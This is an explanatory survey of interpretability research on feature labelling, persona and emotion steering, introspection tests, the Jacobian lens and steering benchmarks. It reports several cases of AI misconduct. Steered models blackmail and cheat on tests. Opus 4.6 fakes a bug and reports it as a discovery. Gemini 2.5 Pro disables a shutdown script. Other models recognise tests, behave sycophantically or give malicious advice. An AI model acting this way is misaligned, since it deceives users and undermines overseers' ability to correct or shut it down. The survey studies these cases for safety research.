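For features that promote recognisable words, labels are better when they draw on both the texts that activate the feature and its effects on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels by asking a judge model which of three sets of steered texts came from the labelled feature, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features of Gemma 2, the judge chose correctly 49 per cent of the time with labels based on activating examples, 57 per cent with labels based on directly promoted tokens, and about 66 per cent with labels that combined both sources with the tokens whose scores changed most under steering. The combined labels were also better than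 those from examples alone at predicting which texts activate the feature.

One feature in one study is active on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. A good label needs both facts, which together describe a feature that leads the model towards phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". In a manual comparison of 100 features whose labels had passed both kinds of test, the description based on examples that activate the feature and the description based on promoted tokens were similar in 41 per cent of cases. They described complementary aspects in 23 per cent, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept in another 23 per cent, and the two had no clear relation in 13 per cent.

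A label meant to predict effects should therefore state what activates the feature, what raising or lowering it changes, and which prompts and strengths were tested. It should include direction and strength because pushing a feature either way can have the same effect, as the steering-grid study found with its disclaimer feature. For Feature A, such a label might read: "This feature is active on 'green', mainly in code, and feeds features for hex colour codes. Suppressing it changes the hex code given for green to the code for blue, but does not change the answer to the grass question. The effect of raising it is untested."

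## Can features for deception, emotion or character control conduct?

A feature for deception might affect only what a model writes about, as a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does, or it might make the model deceive the person it is talking to. Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Sonnet had SAE features for deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and power-seeking, and that manipulating such features changed the model's output. This shows that the features can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily relies on them. The team distinguished knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. A deception feature could be part of Sonnet's knowledge of lies and play no part in any lie it tells.

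Later studies have mostly started from a kind of conduct and then searched for the directions behind it.

### Persona features

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on wrong advice about a single subject has the same effect. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about car maintenance and then asked it for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

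They looked for the features behind this change in four steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before chat training.
2. Measure each feature's average strength on 44 test questions before and after the bad-advice training, and keep the 1,000 features that increased most.
3. Add each of these feature directions to the original model's activations at every token, and have another model grade the answers for malicious, illegal or unethical content.
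4. Adjust the strength for each feature so that at most 10 per cent of the answers are incoherent, and keep the ten features with the largest effects.

The most effective feature, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. It is also active on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, especially those that give the model a role to play. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm or fiction. The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

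The misconduct varied by feature. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors.

The subtraction experiment is better evidence than the addition experiment that the model ordinarily relies on the feature, because it acts on misconduct the model already shows. But unlike an ablation, subtracting a fixed amount at every token can push the reading far below zero, into a state the model may never reach by itself.

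Some evidence for the feature's ordinary role comes from unsteered models. Among the models the team examined, the increase in the feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the others. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

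The feature was much less informative about models fine-tuned on human-written text. It was not very active even when the grader classed a few of these models' answers as misaligned, though many of those answers were nearly incoherent. Wang and colleagues also called their case relatively straightforward, because they already knew which behaviour they were looking for and the fine-tuning was brief.

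The main result has held up in other models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used SAEs to compare four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. The training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. The team searched a million web documents for the likely sources of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. They concluded, however, that subject matter alone is not enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or phrasing typical of a language model also matters.

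### Drivers, protectors and actual causes

Steering that restores good conduct does not necessarily reverse what caused the bad conduct. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examined the 1,000 features whose activation fell most during the bad-advice training. The feature that fell most is active on explanatory articles and on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Boosting it by 0.4 times the typical length of the activations brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models.

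Many of the features that worked best for this purpose had little effect when researchers suppressed them in the original model. The toxic persona feature and related features worked in both directions. OpenAI therefore distinguishes active drivers of misalignment from protective features. One of the ten most effective protective features is most active on grief-filled notices, and its effect on malicious advice would be hard to predict from its label.

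Another follow-up tried to identify the features that had contributed to particular bad answers. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, ranked features by

attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activations at one token of the prompt, ā the average activations over many prompts, and d the feature direction. The gradient g measures how the loss changes as the activations change, and the loss is high when the model finds the answer improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the reading along d by 1 lowers the loss by 0.2, and that the reading on this prompt is 3 above average. The attribution is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A feature that lowers the loss by 0.5 per unit, but whose reading is merely average, gets an attribution of zero. It could produce the answer if someone boosted it, but it didn't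 contribute to this one.

The researchers compared attributions for 35 pairs of misaligned and harmless answers that the same model gave to the same prompts. They then steered with the 100 features this comparison ranked highest. More of these features changed the model's conduct than in another set of 100, chosen because their activity differed most between a misaligned and an aligned model. Steering with randomly chosen SAE features gave a typical range of effects, and many of the selected features had effects outside it.

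In a second case, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature ranked first by attribution in both cases. It is most active on heated political argument, and boosting it makes the text provocative and extreme. In aligned models, boosting it raised misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent, more than any other feature tested. Neither "malice" nor "sycophancy" would be a good name for it. The attributions come from answers the model gave without steering, so they are evidence about what it ordinarily relies on, although the gradient only approximates the effect of removing the feature.

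### Emotion vectors

A standard way to find a direction for an abstract trait without a sparse autoencoder is to take the difference in average activations between texts that show the trait and texts that don't. Researchers have found directions for refusal, sycophancy and "evilness", and Anthropic's persona vectors of August 2025 are directions of this general kind rather than sparse autoencoder features.

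In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to emotions. For each of 171 emotion words, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The vector for an emotion is the model's average activation on that emotion's stories minus the average across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral text.

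The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. In a message about taking a painkiller, changing only the number of milligrams from a safe dose to a dangerous one changed the readings. An emotion's vector is active when that emotion matters at that point in the text, whether the emotion is the user's, a fictional character's or that of the Assistant, the character that the model plays in a chat. A high reading for desperation therefore doesn't show who is desperate, much as an active deception feature doesn't show who is lying.

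To test whether the vectors affect choices, the team asked Sonnet to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. Without steering, activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). The team then added a vector at half the typical length of the activations, but only on the words naming certain activities. "Blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and about 15 per cent with "hostile".

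Other emotions served as the controls. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation the team had measured without steering (r = 0.85). This pattern would not appear if steering with any vector at that strength had the same effect.

The experiments on misconduct used much weaker steering. One was the staged blackmail dilemma described above, which the team ran on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. In another, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. One task required adding up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allows. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so the model could cheat with a formula that works only for such lists.

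| Vector added | Blackmail, one scenario | Cheating, list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", −0.05 | 66% | 100% |

A strength of 0.05 is one twentieth of the typical activation length. By the same Pythagorean calculation as before, a perpendicular push of this size at one layer leaves 99.9 per cent of the original content after rescaling, compared with 62 per cent in the example that clamped a feature to 10 times its maximum. General damage is therefore unlikely to explain the results. Across all seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with "desperate" at a strength of −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1.

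Other emotions had less predictable effects. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so whether an emotion is pleasant can't explain the results. Anger increased blackmail up to a steering strength of about 0.025 and reduced it beyond that. At 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. Suppressing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral doubts. In the coding task, boosting "desperate" made the model cheat with no sign of desperation in its text, whereas suppressing "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters.

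Steering against one fault could also increase another. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Sonnet more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it harsher. One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted disasters. Sonnet normally suggested coincidence and proposed a way to check. With "loving" added at a steering strength of +0.1, it called the ability a gift and encouraged the person to paint more hopeful scenes.

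These results show that steering with the vectors can cause serious misconduct. There is weaker evidence that the vectors contribute to it without steering. In 300 unsteered runs on six versions of the blackmail prompt, the versions that led to more blackmail had higher readings for "desperate" and lower ones for "calm". This is a correlation, and a vector made by averaging may combine several features with different roles. In Haiku 4.5, only one of several desperation features produced blackmail. Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble the influence of an emotion, and stress that these don't imply any subjective experience.

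### Can a model report a concept injected into it?

Anthropic has also used steering to test introspection, in a procedure called concept injection, first published in October 2025. The experimenter tells the model that a thought may have been implanted in its activations, adds a vector for some concept, and asks whether the model detects anything. The vector comes from the model's own activations, not from an SAE.

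The criteria in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) require the model to state that it notices an injected thought and to identify the concept correctly. Mentioning the concept isn't enough, since any steering vector may cause that. Claude Opus 4.1 did best when the injection came about two thirds of the way through the layers. After injections in later layers, it sometimes named the concept without reporting an injected thought, or reported one only after it had written the word. In the latter case, it may have inferred the injection from its own text.

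According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials and almost never reported a thought when none had been injected. The paper also reviews attempts to repeat and explain this result. Vogel found the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Godet found above-chance detection on a task without yes-or-no answers, which is evidence against the explanation that steering makes a model more inclined to answer yes to anything. Lederman and Mahowald investigated another explanation, that the steered model assigns low probability to the preceding text and infers that something is wrong. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned a model to detect steering. It did so with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy and named 71.2 per cent of concepts it had not been trained on, with no false positives.

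The low false-positive rate comes from trials without an injection, so it can't show how a model would respond to a random vector of the same size. Detecting an injection might require only registering that something is unusual, but naming the concept requires the vector's content to affect the answer. The experiment thus shows that an injected concept can cause a correct report. Determining whether a model's everyday statements about itself depend on its activations in the same way would require evidence of how those activations lead to the statements.

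### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic presented evidence on that route in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which a small store of information, the global workspace, is available to many processes in the brain. The researchers tested whether language models have something that works similarly, and took no position on whether models have experiences.

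Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that a given set of activations tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. It takes its name from the Jacobian, a table that records how much each number in one list changes when someone slightly changes each number in another. The researchers computed

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, and h_final is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same token or a later one. They took the average over all such pairs of tokens in 1,000 prompts. Averaging matters because a table for a single prompt would mix the general tendency to say a word with the use of the concept in that prompt. The lens then skips all the remaining layers and uses J in their place:

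lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's output matrix, with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The norm function rescales the list, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities without changing their order.

This invented example uses a three-number residual stream and ignores the rescaling. Suppose that h is (3, 1, 7), that the rows of W for "ant" and "spider" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and that the later layers swap the first two numbers on average. Then J × h is (1, 3, 7), and the scores are 1 for "ant" and 3 for "spider". An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to h and would give the wrong order, with 3 for "ant" and 1 for "spider". Each word's direction at the chosen layer, called its J-lens vector, is its row of W multiplied by J, which gives (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1, 0) for "ant".

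The researchers changed activations mainly by swapping the amounts of two such vectors. In the example, h contains 3 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector. Swapping these amounts leaves the third number unchanged and gives (1, 3, 7), which the lens decodes as "ant". A swap reuses amounts already present, so it is less likely than clamping at 10 times the maximum to put the model into a state it never normally reaches.

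The J-lens can show only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and the lens doesn't show how the words in its list are related. At some positions the list makes no sense to a reader, and in roughly the first third of the layers it is mostly noise. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version, the J++ lens, which fits separate Jacobians to clusters of activations and largely discards those that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

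### Changing a step in the model's reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

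The "spider" vector might already partly encode the answer "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly rather than the reasoning. To check this, the team compared the "spider" swap with a swap of the answers' own vectors. The "spider" swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model used the concept before working out the answer.

A further experiment tested whether any direction for the concept would work as well. The researchers made concept vectors by averaging activations, without using the J-lens. They then split each vector into the part that a few J-lens vectors can reproduce and the remainder, and repeated the swaps with each part on two-step questions and on a simpler task in which the model thinks of something, such as a sport, and then names it.

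| What the researchers swapped | Naming task | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the averaged vector that matches J-lens vectors | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens readings held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Success in the naming task meant that the new item was among the model's five most probable words, while in the two-step questions the new answer had to rank first. The remainder contains about 93 per cent of the averaged vector's variance in the naming task and 85 to 90 per cent in the two-step questions. It is a more demanding control than a random direction because it also carries information about the concept. Yet it had much less effect, and most of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented it from changing the J-lens readings.

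The team also repeated the injection test with J-lens vectors. After they injected a concept into the user's message, Sonnet reported it in most trials but didn't write the word elsewhere in its reply. Disabling 1 per cent of the attention heads in the relevant layers, chosen because they pass J-lens vectors from token to token, reduced the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it. These results identify part of the route from injection to report, which the original introspection experiment had left open.

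Swaps often fail, which limits what one can conclude from them. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps with months, animals and number words. The model gave the intended new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures occurred when the original concept had a weak J-lens reading before the swap, especially with number words. The model may represent small numbers in some other way.

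### What suppression leaves intact

A model can use some of what it knows without these directions. The team gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" and "French" vectors. When asked for the language of the passage, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" was on the J-lens list in all these tasks, but only some of the tasks depended on it.

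The same division appeared when the researchers suppressed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token. They excluded vectors for words the model was about to output, so as to disrupt its reasoning rather than just block its answer. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance on summarising, translating, completing analogies and writing sonnets fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on multiple-choice questions, judging the sentiment of a text and copying an answer out of a passage barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the intermediate steps were then in the text.

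Suppressing the vectors also changed how Sonnet 4.5 and two Opus models described their own experience. They still wrote fluently, but in a detached and mechanical tone, whereas control changes of the same size made little difference. Their descriptions of other people's experiences became equally flat, so the effect was not specific to self-description. This suppression result therefore shows that the vectors contribute to how the models write about experience, but it is not evidence that the models have experiences.

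This is stronger evidence that the model ordinarily relies on these directions than most steering experiments provide. The swaps and suppressions act on directions that are already active, the effects are specific to certain tasks, and the controls include both random directions and the remainders. The evidence applies to the kinds of task the team tested, and they could not predict whether a new task would depend on J-lens vectors.

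### Deception in the J-lens

The J-lens can reveal signs of dishonesty that are absent from a model's output. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert a fake one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the J-lens list as the model decided this, and "fake" appeared before it had written any word related to deception. The researchers also examined a model that Anthropic's training had taught to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests that gave no opportunity to cheat, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" were prominent on the J-lens list at the start of its replies. They were almost absent in a comparison model without that training.

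Such readings are evidence about what the model represents, and they are more closely tied to actual lying than a feature found by searching for texts about lies. They don't prove that the words cause the conduct. A reading with no sign of deception also wouldn't prove that the model is honest, because a well-practised form of misconduct might bypass the J-lens vectors, as continuing a Spanish passage does. During audits, labs also alter a model's representation of being tested, and the results imply that good conduct in a test may partly depend on the model recognising the test.

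A training experiment provides the most direct evidence that honest conduct can rely on J-lens directions. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. They never trained it on how to carry out the tasks. They tested it on uninterrupted tasks, including 27 in which an agent had already faked a bug and the model had to write a progress report. A grader scored each report from 0 for an open admission to 1 for presenting the fake as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07.

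Words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" had also become more prominent on the J-lens list. When the team suppressed the vectors for 176 such words, the trained model's score rose to 0.22, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. The suppression can't have caused dishonesty through general damage, because the untrained model would have got worse too. On a second test, in which the model received hidden instructions to mislead users, training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05. Suppressing 63 word vectors raised it only to 0.23, and the untrained model's score also rose, to 0.48. Some of the improvement on this test must depend on words outside the list or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

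## Does feature steering work better than simpler methods?

A user who wants a model to write about baseball can ask it to, and a developer who wants a lasting change can fine-tune the model on examples. Neither has to find or label a feature first. Another alternative to steering with SAE features is to make a steering vector directly from labelled examples.

### Steering by subtracting averages

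Any direction can steer a model, whether it comes from an SAE, from a single neuron's output weights or from somewhere else. The simplest way to get a direction for a chosen concept is the difference of means, a version of which produced the emotion vectors described earlier. If x stands for the activations on a text, the formula is:

v = (average of x with the concept) − (average of x without it)

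Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector w. The dot product x · w is used to detect the concept, and adding αw steers the model towards it with strength α.

Suppose the activations are (3, 6) and (5, 4) on two texts about baseball, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) on two texts on other subjects. The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so v is (3, 4) and w is (0.6, 0.8). The readings along w are 6.6 and 6.2 for the baseball texts and 1.2 and 1.6 for the others, so a threshold of 4 separates them.

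Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as ordinary English grammar. Any other difference between the sets, such as a more cheerful tone in the baseball texts, will also affect the result, as it does in the contrastive search for SAE features.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared SAE features with the alternatives on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. It took 500 concepts per layer from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly represented it. The other trained methods learned each concept from up to 144 examples. Half were responses that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept, and half were ordinary responses from the model under test. The examples for each concept cost less than one cent to produce.

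To test steering, they gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept. A judge model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero for concept, instruction or fluency makes the overall score zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a reply to AxBench that uses the same scoring, gives examples from Gemma 2 9B. With a feature for alcohol clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The response scored 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. With a feature for China clamped, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That response scored 2 for concept but 0 for instruction,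 and so 0 overall.

Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept, then measured the result on the other half.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
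| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for a response with 1 on all three criteria. An average of 0.17 therefore means that at least 83 per cent of the attempts to steer with an SAE feature scored zero on at least one criterion. The difference of means did somewhat better, beating the SAE feature in 59 per cent of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

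The result for ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, shows that adding a single direction can achieve much more than this. ReFT-r1 steers exactly as the difference of means and the SAE feature do, but its direction is better because it is trained both to make responses containing the concept more likely and to detect the concept. Training on the output alone isn't enough, since another method that learned a vector that way came last, with an average of 0.03.

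### Why did SAEs do much better in the 2026 reply?

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs scored poorly partly because many feature labels described particular words instead of broader ideas. They therefore also tried choosing the feature that best separated the training examples for each concept. These features were much better at detecting concepts but didn't improve steering, with an average score of 0.157 compared with 0.165 for the original features. Arad and colleagues had more success on the same benchmark by keeping only features with a strong effect on the output.

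Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automated labels with the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run posts from one forum, such as the one on sports, through the model and the SAE, and record the share of each post's tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Treat each feature as a detector that predicts a tag, such as "baseball", whenever this share exceeds a threshold.
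3. Score every pairing of a feature and a tag on both specificity and sensitivity, with a correction for how common the tag is.
4. Discard rare tags and features with very little effect on the output, and keep the 50 best pairs.

They clamped the chosen features in Gemma 2 9B and scored the responses as in AxBench. For several of the eleven forums, the overall score was about as high as the score Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the features nearly matched it on the concept score alone. Most of prompting's advantage must therefore come from following the instruction and writing fluently.

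The improvement doesn't seem to come from a more lenient test. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features using their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. They write that Wu and colleagues used one steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this can't explain the difference either. Part of the gain came from selecting better features, since the selected features steered better than random ones even with their old labels.

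Wu and colleagues started with a list of concepts and tested whether the SAE could produce each one. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the pairs that matched best, so they showed that an SAE contains some features that steer well, but not that it has one for every concept a user might need. Their comparison with LoRA is also uneven, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts. Prompting improved when the labels became simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. The researchers also could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the method.

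### What the benchmark leaves out

The judge model in AxBench makes mistakes. When asked to reword "The chicken is ready to eat", a model with a feature labelled "cavalry" clamped wrote about a horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. The judge also gave 0 when the model, steered with a feature for Spain, wrote a code comment in Spanish. Jørgensen and Hansen had a small group of students rate responses as well. The students generally gave higher ratings than the judge on some scores, but the trial provided no clear evidence that the judge favours one steering method over another.

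AxBench's task suits prompting, because developers train chat models to follow instructions and mentioning a topic on request is an easy one. The benchmark doesn't test whether a method can remove a behaviour, or whether the method's effect persists when a user tries to override it. Wu and colleagues mention one removal task on which SAEs did well, in which Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from using regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in its code. AxBench also doesn't measure side effects on unrelated behaviour, which were sometimes as large as the intended effects in Anthropic's social-bias study. Steering can also weaken a model's safety training.

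Prompting is a less obvious choice when the aim is to change what a model believes about its situation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes such a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misconduct in existing alignment tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but largely because the model had become better at recognising tests. Telling it that it was not being tested might have made it more suspicious. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the vector was the difference in activations between prompts telling the model it was in a test and prompts telling it it was talking to a real user. SAE features did no better than this vector. The case therefore favours steering over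 prompting but gives no reason to prefer SAEs as the source of the direction.

SAEs may do better in other parts of the model. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, trained them on queries, the numbers that determine which earlier tokens an attention layer draws information from. They averaged the feature strengths over labelled examples of each kind of output. To steer, they let the model write a first answer, then moved its feature strengths step by step towards the average for the desired kind and away from the others. In one test, the model had to find a short, safe or long path through a grid described in words. The method matched or beat prompting on this and two other tasks. But prompting was a weak baseline on the grid task, where a Qwen model given worked examples succeeded on 29.3 per cent of short paths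 and fewer than 4 per cent of safe or long ones. The method also needs labelled examples, as the difference of means does.

### Detecting a known concept

A feature that steers poorly could still be a good detector. Wu and colleagues tested detection on about 72 new texts per concept. Some were deliberately difficult, using a word related to the concept in a different sense. The measure below is the probability that a method gives a higher reading to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

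| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a judge model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Counting words | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 |

Choosing the feature with examples instead of by its label removes about 90 per cent of the gap between the SAE and the difference of means, so most of the SAE's poor performance comes from matching concepts to the wrong features. The ranking barely changed when the researchers reduced the share of texts containing the concept to about 1 per cent.

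A classifier that counts words and never looks inside the model does nearly as well as the best methods, so the other scores should be treated with some caution. It does well in part because text written by language models has statistical quirks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a method could gain some accuracy by recognising the writer. Differences of a few hundredths between the top scores are weak evidence of which method would work best on real conversations.

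The probe was also among the best at detection and the worst at steering, as expected given Drechsel and Herbold's finding that different directions suit the two tasks.

Probes that read SAE features generally did not hold up better than ordinary probes on data unlike their training examples, although Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted that they would. The team made this prediction because an ordinary probe reads the raw activations, where it can pick up accidental patterns in its training set. A probe that reads only a few SAE features has fewer such patterns to use, and a person can check what it relies on. One possible reason for the result is that the SAE computes its feature strengths from the activations, so the strengths contain no information that the activations lack, and they omit whatever the SAE fails to capture. The team also had poor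 results when it used SAEs for unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a model.

### Finding an unknown concept

Defenders of SAEs usually argue that these comparisons test the wrong use. To build a probe or subtract averages, a researcher has to know which concept to look for. An SAE produces a list of features without the researcher specifying any concepts, and some of those features may be surprising. Nanda makes the same distinction, saying that SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model but performed worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept was known.

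The DeepMind team cites three discoveries made with the help of SAEs as evidence. Researchers found that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and that a model plans ahead without saying so. They also found a goal that others had hidden in a model through fine-tuning. The hidden goal is the most informative case because the experimenters knew the right answer and the investigators did not. The other two show that SAEs can lead to real discoveries, but not how often SAEs miss something important.

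Discovery and control can also be separate stages of the same project. A researcher might notice a feature in an SAE, hypothesize which concept it represents, and then collect examples of that concept to build a better detector or steering vector. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is an example of discovery, since OpenAI's researchers found it without looking for fictional villains.

### DeepMind's pragmatic turn

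Nanda and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that they had moved away from trying to almost completely reverse-engineer networks. They now start with a safety problem and choose a proxy task, which is a measurable task on current models where success would be evidence of progress on that problem. They try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning.

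The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction accuracy at a given level of sparsity, without knowing how a given error would affect anyone using the SAE. It learned much more from testing SAEs on practical tasks. The team did not consider SAEs useless, but gave SAE research a lower priority because the benefits did not seem to justify the field's level of investment. Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 the same month.

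An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the new approach. While solving mathematics problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team fixed this without needing access to the model's activations. They read its reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

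One objection to the announcement was that important discoveries often come from curiosity and can't be planned around a practical goal. Nanda and colleagues accept that this may be true and that part of the field should continue basic research. But they argue that too many researchers already prefer it, and they suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project is producing anything.

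### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's researchers developed another method for finding unknown concepts, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the SAE's list of feature strengths with a written description. The autoencoder has two modules, both made from copies of the model under study:

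- The **activation verbaliser** receives one token's activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
- The **activation reconstructor** reads only this text and tries to reproduce the original activations.

Training reduces the squared distance between the original and reconstructed activations, as in an SAE. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement. The verbaliser writes several descriptions, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

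Starting from plain copies didn't work, because the verbaliser had never been trained on activations in this position and produced nonsense. The team therefore first trained both modules on summaries of the text that had produced the activations. After this, the reconstructions explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance, and the main training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

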